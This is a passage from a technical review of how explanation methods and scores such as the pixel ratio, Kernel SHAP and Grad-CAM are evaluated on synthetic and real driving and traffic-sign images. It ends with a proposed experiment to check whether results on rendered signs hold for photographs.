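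A score calculated this way could miss the change that comparing real and synthetic footage is meant to find. Good robustness on each kind of image would not be enough either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that stability under small changes does not establish that a simulation corresponds to reality. For example, a model's maps could highlight the kerb in photographs and the guard rail in renderings, and remain stable under small changes to either kind of image.

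Explanation quality scores may be more reliable on some kinds of image than others. On aerial photographs, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found robustness scores the most reliable, while localisation and complexity scores worked poorly for classes that cover much of the picture. Faithfulness scores had a similar problem, because removing part of a large class leaves plenty of evidence for it. Roads cover much of a driving image, so removing one stretch may barely affect a road-segmentation model's output, even if the explanation map is correct. A simulator with wider or emptier roads could therefore change the score without changing how the model makes its predictions.

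Complexity scores can still help predict collisions. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real recordings from nuScenes to study three networks that plan a car's path from six cameras. They measured how concentrated each explanation was, how widely it spread within each camera's view and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. Together, these three measures distinguished planned paths that would hit something from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.77. The number and arrangement of nearby objects alone gave AUCs between 0.55 and 0.64, so crowded streets alone do not explain the result.

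Overall concentration was the most informative measure for two of the three planners, and spread within each view was the most informative for the third. When the maps came from RISE instead of the paper's own method, the average AUC fell to 0.67. A developer who set a warning threshold in simulation would therefore have to check it on real footage for each planner and explanation method, because rendering could make the maps more or less concentrated without changing the risk of a collision.

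## Synthetic images as a test bed for explanation methods

Rendered images are attractive for testing explanation methods because a graphics program can change one factor, such as the weather, and leave the rest alone. Two collections of real footage differ in streets, cameras, weather and people all at once, so it is hard to tell why their explanation scores differ. The program's exact labels also make it easy to measure how much of an explanation map's weight lies on a traffic sign. The drawback, according to *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), is a trade-off between realism and knowing the right answer.

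### Six sets of rendered traffic signs

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that renders German traffic signs with dirt, scratches and faded paint, and a published set of 105,500 images of 211 signs. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same program to test the common rule of thumb that a healthy classifier's explanation map highlights the object, while a map that highlights the background indicates a misleading shortcut.

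The six rendered datasets show the same 82 signs, with 500 training images and 600 test images per sign. In three of the datasets, each sign stands where German traffic rules make it most likely, so a wildlife warning appears in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings are chosen at random. Within each group of three, one dataset always shows the signs straight on, and in the other two the camera is turned sideways by an angle with a standard deviation of about 13 or 27 degrees.

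Tying the background to the sign also ties the lighting to it, because the program lights each sign with the panoramic photograph used as its background. Of the 70 urban panoramas, 13 show night scenes, compared with four of the 70 natural ones. Light from street lamps on a sign therefore suggests an urban background even when the surroundings are cropped out, and any weight an explanation map gives to that light will count as weight on the sign.

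Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the older ResNet50 as classifiers on each dataset. They applied Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM to every classifier, using the same 16,400 test images, which had tied backgrounds and a straight-on camera. Kernel SHAP hid squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so its maps have only seven by seven cells.

### Computing the pixel ratio

The pixel ratio is the share of a map's positive weight that lies on the sign:

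pixel ratio = Σ_(p on the sign) max(aₚ, 0) / Σ_(all p) max(aₚ, 0)

Here aₚ is the map's weight at pixel p. (*Extremal Contours* (2025) uses a very similar measure under the name relevance mass accuracy.)

Suppose a map has four cells of equal size. The first lies entirely on the sign and has a weight of 0.5. The second has a weight of 0.3 and lies half on the sign. The other two show only background and have weights of 0.2 and −0.1. Half of the second cell's weight counts as on the sign, and the negative weight is excluded, so the pixel ratio is (0.5 + 0.15)/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.65. Sielemann and colleagues at one point define the denominator as the sum of absolute weights in the whole image, which would give 0.59 here. But in their worked example, which comes to 0.80, they divide by the positive weight alone.

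In a coarse map, cells on the edge of the sign put weight on the background even if the network used only the sign, so the ratio rarely reaches 1. The ratio also depends on the sign's size, because a map with equal weight everywhere scores the share of the image that the sign covers.

For ConvNeXt-Small trained on random backgrounds and a straight-on camera, the study's average ratio was 0.74 on rectangular signs, 0.67 on circular ones and 0.62 on triangular ones. A rectangle fills the box around it, a circle fills 79 per cent of it and a triangle fills half, so a uniform map would probably produce the same order. Sielemann and colleagues found that the order persisted with smaller cells, but smaller cells don't remove the effect of area. Dividing each ratio by the sign's share of the image would remove it.

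### The effect of tied backgrounds

Area does not affect comparisons between networks, since all of them saw the same test images. The table gives the average pixel ratios.

| Network and camera variation in training | SHAP, random | SHAP, tied | Grad-CAM, random | Grad-CAM, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, none | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
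| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, none | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet50, none | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| ResNet50, medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet50, high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

With Kernel SHAP, training on tied backgrounds lowered the ratio by 0.005 to 0.026 in eight of the nine comparisons, the exception being ResNet50 with high camera variation. With Grad-CAM, it lowered the ratio by 0.004 to 0.128 in seven of the nine. The ratio rose for ResNet50 with medium camera variation, and it rose by 0.041 for ConvNeXt-Small with no camera variation. Camera variation had no consistent effect.

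The study's 95 per cent intervals are narrow (at most ±0.0035 for SHAP and ±0.007 for Grad-CAM), but they cover only the variation between images. Each ratio comes from one trained network, and retraining might move it by more than that. Counting how many of the nine comparisons fall in the expected direction avoids this problem. If tied backgrounds had no effect, each comparison would be equally likely to fall either way, and the chance of eight or more falling in the expected direction would be 2 per cent, or 9 per cent for seven or more. The effect is therefore probably real, at least for SHAP, but its size for any one network is uncertain. Sielemann and colleagues trained two further copies of every network to measure accuracy, and computing maps for those would show how much retraining changes the ratios.

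The effect is also small compared with the weight that lies off the sign even when backgrounds are random. ConvNeXt-Small, trained with the camera straight on, had 37 per cent of its SHAP weight off the sign with tied backgrounds and 34 per cent with random ones. Random backgrounds give no information about which sign is in the picture, so most of the off-sign weight must come from something else, such as the coarse cells or the network's use of the sign's outline.

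Sielemann and colleagues tested the effect of a sign's outline by retraining each network on 25 round signs. The pixel ratio rose by 0.027 to 0.080, more than it changed when the backgrounds varied under the same method. They attribute the rise to the signs' shared shape: the outline no longer helps to tell them apart, so the contrast between a sign and its surroundings matters less. That is plausible, but these networks also had 25 classes to learn instead of 82, and 12,500 training images instead of 41,000, which could also explain the rise. To separate these explanations, they would need to train a network on 25 signs of mixed shapes.

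They also conclude that networks with more parameters give more weight to the background. The Grad-CAM results fit this in all six training sets, with ResNet50 giving the background the least weight, ConvNeXt-Tiny more and ConvNeXt-Small the most. In the SHAP results, however, ConvNeXt-Small gives the background less weight than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny in all six, although once by only 0.001. An engineer who wanted the ConvNeXt model with less background weight would therefore choose a different one depending on the explanation method. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are also nearly the same size (about 26 and 29 million parameters), so size can hardly explain the large gap between them.

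### Why background weight does not prove a fault

The networks' average accuracies ranged from 99.15 to 99.89 per cent across all combinations of training and test backgrounds. Networks trained on tied backgrounds did better than the others on tied backgrounds, by up to 0.04 percentage points (about 20 of the 49,200 test images), and usually did worse on random backgrounds, by up to 0.08 points. Sielemann and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 for the advantage on tied backgrounds. Their test overstates the number of independent comparisons because it counts the best and the last version of each training run separately, but the direction of the advantage is consistent.

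Using the background therefore helped slightly where the background was informative. If wildlife warning signs usually stand in the countryside, a classifier can sensibly treat trees as weak evidence for one. The same habit becomes a fault when a road crew puts up a temporary sign in an unusual place. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for the reason a classifier gives weight to the background, rather than treat that weight as harmful in itself.

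A high pixel ratio doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies on the right features either. If every stop sign in the training set had the same sticker in one corner, a classifier could learn the sticker and ignore the word "STOP", and its map would still lie entirely on the sign.

Accuracy this close to 100 per cent doesn't show precisely how much the networks relied on the background. Changing the background could cut the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the predicted class. The program could easily render each sign again in front of another background, and recording the change in probability would measure the reliance directly.

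### Answers about the data and answers about the model

A mask shows where the sign is. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that nobody can draw a similar mask of what the network used, because that evidence is internal to the model. Sarpong and Commey describe an error in which the explanation map fits the annotation perfectly even though the model relied on something outside it.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about the data (which features determine the label) from ground truth about the model (which features change its output). A designer of synthetic data controls only the first. *OpenXAI* (2022) warns that a network trained on labels that depend on features A and B is not guaranteed to use those features.

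In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) designed images in which only a drawn shape could reveal the class. They drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They randomised colour, size, angle and position, and gave all six classes the same mix of backgrounds. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on new backgrounds. On this basis, Domeniconi and colleagues treat the shape's pixels as the correct explanation.

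The high accuracy rules out heavy use of the background to guess the class, but it doesn't establish that the network used the whole shape. One corner is enough to distinguish a square from a circle. If the network relied on that corner, a map highlighting only the corner would be faithful but would score badly against the full square. For an empty circle, the background visible through the middle is evidence that the circle is empty, so a method that correctly highlights the middle will score worse if the answer map covers only the outline.

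The benchmark is mainly used to test the scores that researchers rely on to judge explanations when the correct explanation is unknown. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten explanation methods on the shapes and checked which scores were best for the maps closest to the known answer. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the highlighted parts of an image, did worst. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect Average Drop because nothing is hidden from the network. Their own score, ARCC, did best. It combines three measures: the effect of removing high-weight pixels compared with low-weight ones, how little the map changes when the rest of the image is hidden, and how little of the image the map covers.

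They then used ARCC to rank explanation methods on 1,000 ordinary photographs. This step assumes that a score that works on flat coloured shapes also works on photographs. They offer some support for this by repeating the check on a second synthetic dataset, where ARCC did about as well as its removal component alone. They acknowledge that the shapes lack the variety of natural scenes.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 invented bird species, each with a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To measure how much a network relies on the beak, they rendered the same bird without it and recorded how far the network's score fell. The program draws whatever was behind the beak, so there is no black patch to confuse the network. Birds with missing parts are also familiar to the network because the training set includes them. The same procedure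 works for objects in the background.

Removing one part at a time can understate the importance of parts that substitute for each other, which Hesse and colleagues accept as a simplification. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both receive an importance of zero although the network needs one of them. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the uncertainty about what a network has learned by pairing synthetic tables of numbers with hand-built networks whose workings are known, but nobody could build a driving model by hand in the same way.

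### Conspicuous features

Synthetic benchmarks also tend to make the right answer stand out. The shapes are blocks of plain colour on busy drawings, and traffic signs are designed to catch the eye. A method that highlighted whatever was conspicuous would do well on both, even if its output didn't depend on the network.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how much this matters by training networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark partly covered 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help. In the third, no training picture had it. The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures watermarked in the same proportions and 0.79 when the watermark was equally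 common on cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods, for test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average weight in the watermarked area by the average weight over the whole picture, so an area with no special importance scores 1 whatever its size. The pixel ratio lacks this correction for area. The score was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, for all three groups of networks. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the score, while whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as a clue or as irrelevant explained 2 to 3 per cent.

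An engineer looking for shortcuts would have flagged all three groups of networks, but been right about only one. The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most weight.

However, the result does not establish that the maps misdescribe the networks, because a feature can affect a network's output without carrying information about the class. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when half the pictures had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark affected their output and a faithful map might well highlight it. This explanation fits the networks trained on the uninformative watermark less well, because the watermark barely affected their accuracy. Clark and colleagues note that such a network may still process the watermark to cancel its effect on the fur underneath.

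Their test with inverted colours is more damaging. They retrained the networks on images in which dark pixels had high values and light pixels low ones. The images contained the same information and the networks did about as well, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less weight than the same area without a watermark. This is probably because these methods scale a pixel's weight by its numerical value, so a bright watermark gets little weight when bright pixels have low values.

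The five methods did not include Grad-CAM or Kernel SHAP, and all the networks had one fairly standard design. Other methods may follow conspicuous features less closely. In the planted-cue control on the steering network, for instance, the counterfactual map gave the patch less than its share of the weight when the network had learned to ignore it. Kernel SHAP has a related weakness, though, because hiding a region hardly changes the image if the region is already close to the colour used to hide it. The traffic-sign study hid regions with a value of zero. If that means black, night-time backgrounds would receive little weight whatever the network had learned about them.

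Two easily computed baselines would show how much this affects the traffic-sign results. Sielemann and colleagues could compute the pixel ratio for an edge filter, which does not use the network, and for networks with scrambled weights. If either scored about 0.65 on the same images, a trained network's score of 0.65 would not be evidence that it relied on the sign.

### Whether results on rendered signs hold for photographs

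Sielemann and colleagues trained and tested all their networks on rendered signs. To relate their results to real images, they cite accuracies from the earlier *Synset Signset Germany* paper, measured on GTSRB, a standard collection of photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. A ConvNeXt-Small trained on rendered signs classified 98.3 per cent of these photographs correctly, compared with 99.9 per cent for one trained on photographs. Training on a set of signs made with CARLA gave only 76.4 per cent.

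The match is much worse in the opposite direction. The network trained on photographs got 89.4 per cent of the rendered signs right, and 87.4 per cent of those made with a simpler rendering engine. *Synset Signset Germany* attributes the gap to the difficulty of the rendered images, which include night scenes, glare and heavy shadows. Alternatively, networks trained on photographs may rely on something the renderings lack.

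Equal accuracy on real and synthetic images would not show that the explanations were alike, because a network could correctly recognise a "give way" sign by its outline in a photograph and by the exact red of its border in a rendering.

The original paper reports three pixel ratios for a ResNet-18 trained on the GTSRB photographs, all measured on rendered images: 0.74 without motion blur, 0.63 with moderate blur and 0.58 with strong blur. A comparison between real and rendered signs would be more informative, but the paper gives no ratio for photographs, so readers cannot tell whether 0.74 is typical of the same network on real signs.

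The fall in scores with blur may not reflect worse explanations either. Blur spreads the sign's colours over neighbouring pixels. The mask probably keeps the sharp outline, because the program adds blur after drawing the scene. Part of the sign's image would then lie outside the mask, and even a perfectly faithful map would score lower.

According to the paper, the images are realistic enough for training, but testing requires considerably more realism because effects measured on synthetic images must correspond in size to effects on real ones.

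Hesse and colleagues offer a little indirect support for transfer. They tested a more realistic version of their birds, with photographed backgrounds and textured parts, and got similar results. They attribute this to the networks having learned to ignore the additions. That reason applies to networks trained on the realistic images, but not to a frozen model trained only on photographs and then tested on renderings.

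The results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues are less encouraging, because their ranking of explanation methods changed with the kind of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then made time series from the distances between the centre of each silhouette and the points on its outline. They also built a test on tables of numbers. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, Kernel SHAP beat LIME on the silhouettes (0.34 to 0.29) and on the tables (0.60 to 0.56), but on the time series it scored 0.01 to LIME's 0.44. They suspect that Kernel SHAP failed there because it treated each moment separately. The ranking also depended on the score used. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity of six methods but the highest score for separating relevant from irrelevant regions. Photographs and renderings of a street are much more alike than silhouettes and time series, so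 rankings of methods on them may well agree better. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues still recommend synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real data, not a substitute.

### An experiment to validate the test bed

Traffic signs are a good subject for a direct test because researchers can move a sign from place to place and photograph it against different backgrounds, without editing the images.

1. Photograph ten real signs on the same pole in front of 20 backgrounds, half urban and half rural. Take two photographs of each scene from slightly different positions, which makes 400 in all. Trace the signs by hand.
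2. Take a panorama at each place and use it to render the same 200 scenes.
3. Train networks that rely on the background to different degrees, by tying it to the sign in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training images. Train several copies at each level, some on photographs and some on renderings, then freeze them.
4. Measure how much each network really uses the background. Keep the sign, change the place, and record how far the probability of the correct class moves. Do this separately for photographs and renderings.
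5. Compute maps with every explanation method on both kinds of image, and divide each pixel ratio by the sign's share of the picture.
6. Repeat the fifth step with scrambled networks and an edge filter.

The third step is adapted from *Hide and Seek* (2026), which added a coloured block to a growing share of the training images and checked whether explanations gave less weight to real features as the networks came to depend on the block. For its own method, the correlation between that weight and accuracy on clean images was 0.82 on one dataset and 0.85 on another. A method is less likely to pass a graded test by luck than a comparison of two networks. It would also help to include a dull clue that matters and a bright one that does not, so that a method can't succeed by highlighting whatever stands out.

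The fourth step provides a reference for checking explanation methods without using any of them. If a network uses the background more in renderings than in photographs, its explanation maps should differ between the two, and a method that gives the same map for both is wrong.

Rendered signs would be good enough for choosing an explanation method if the methods that best track the measured reliance in renderings also did so in photographs. Using a rendering to estimate how much weight a network gives the background would also require the rendering's ratio to match the photograph's about as closely as the ratios for two photographs of the same scene match each other.

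A much easier first step would use the existing GTSRB photographs. The dataset supplies a box around each sign, and the shape of every German sign is known, so a program could produce approximate masks. One could then compute pixel ratios for the same frozen ResNet-18 on those photographs and on the rendered versions of the same 43 signs. This would give a figure from real photographs to compare with the 0.74, although the backgrounds would not match and a difference could have several causes.
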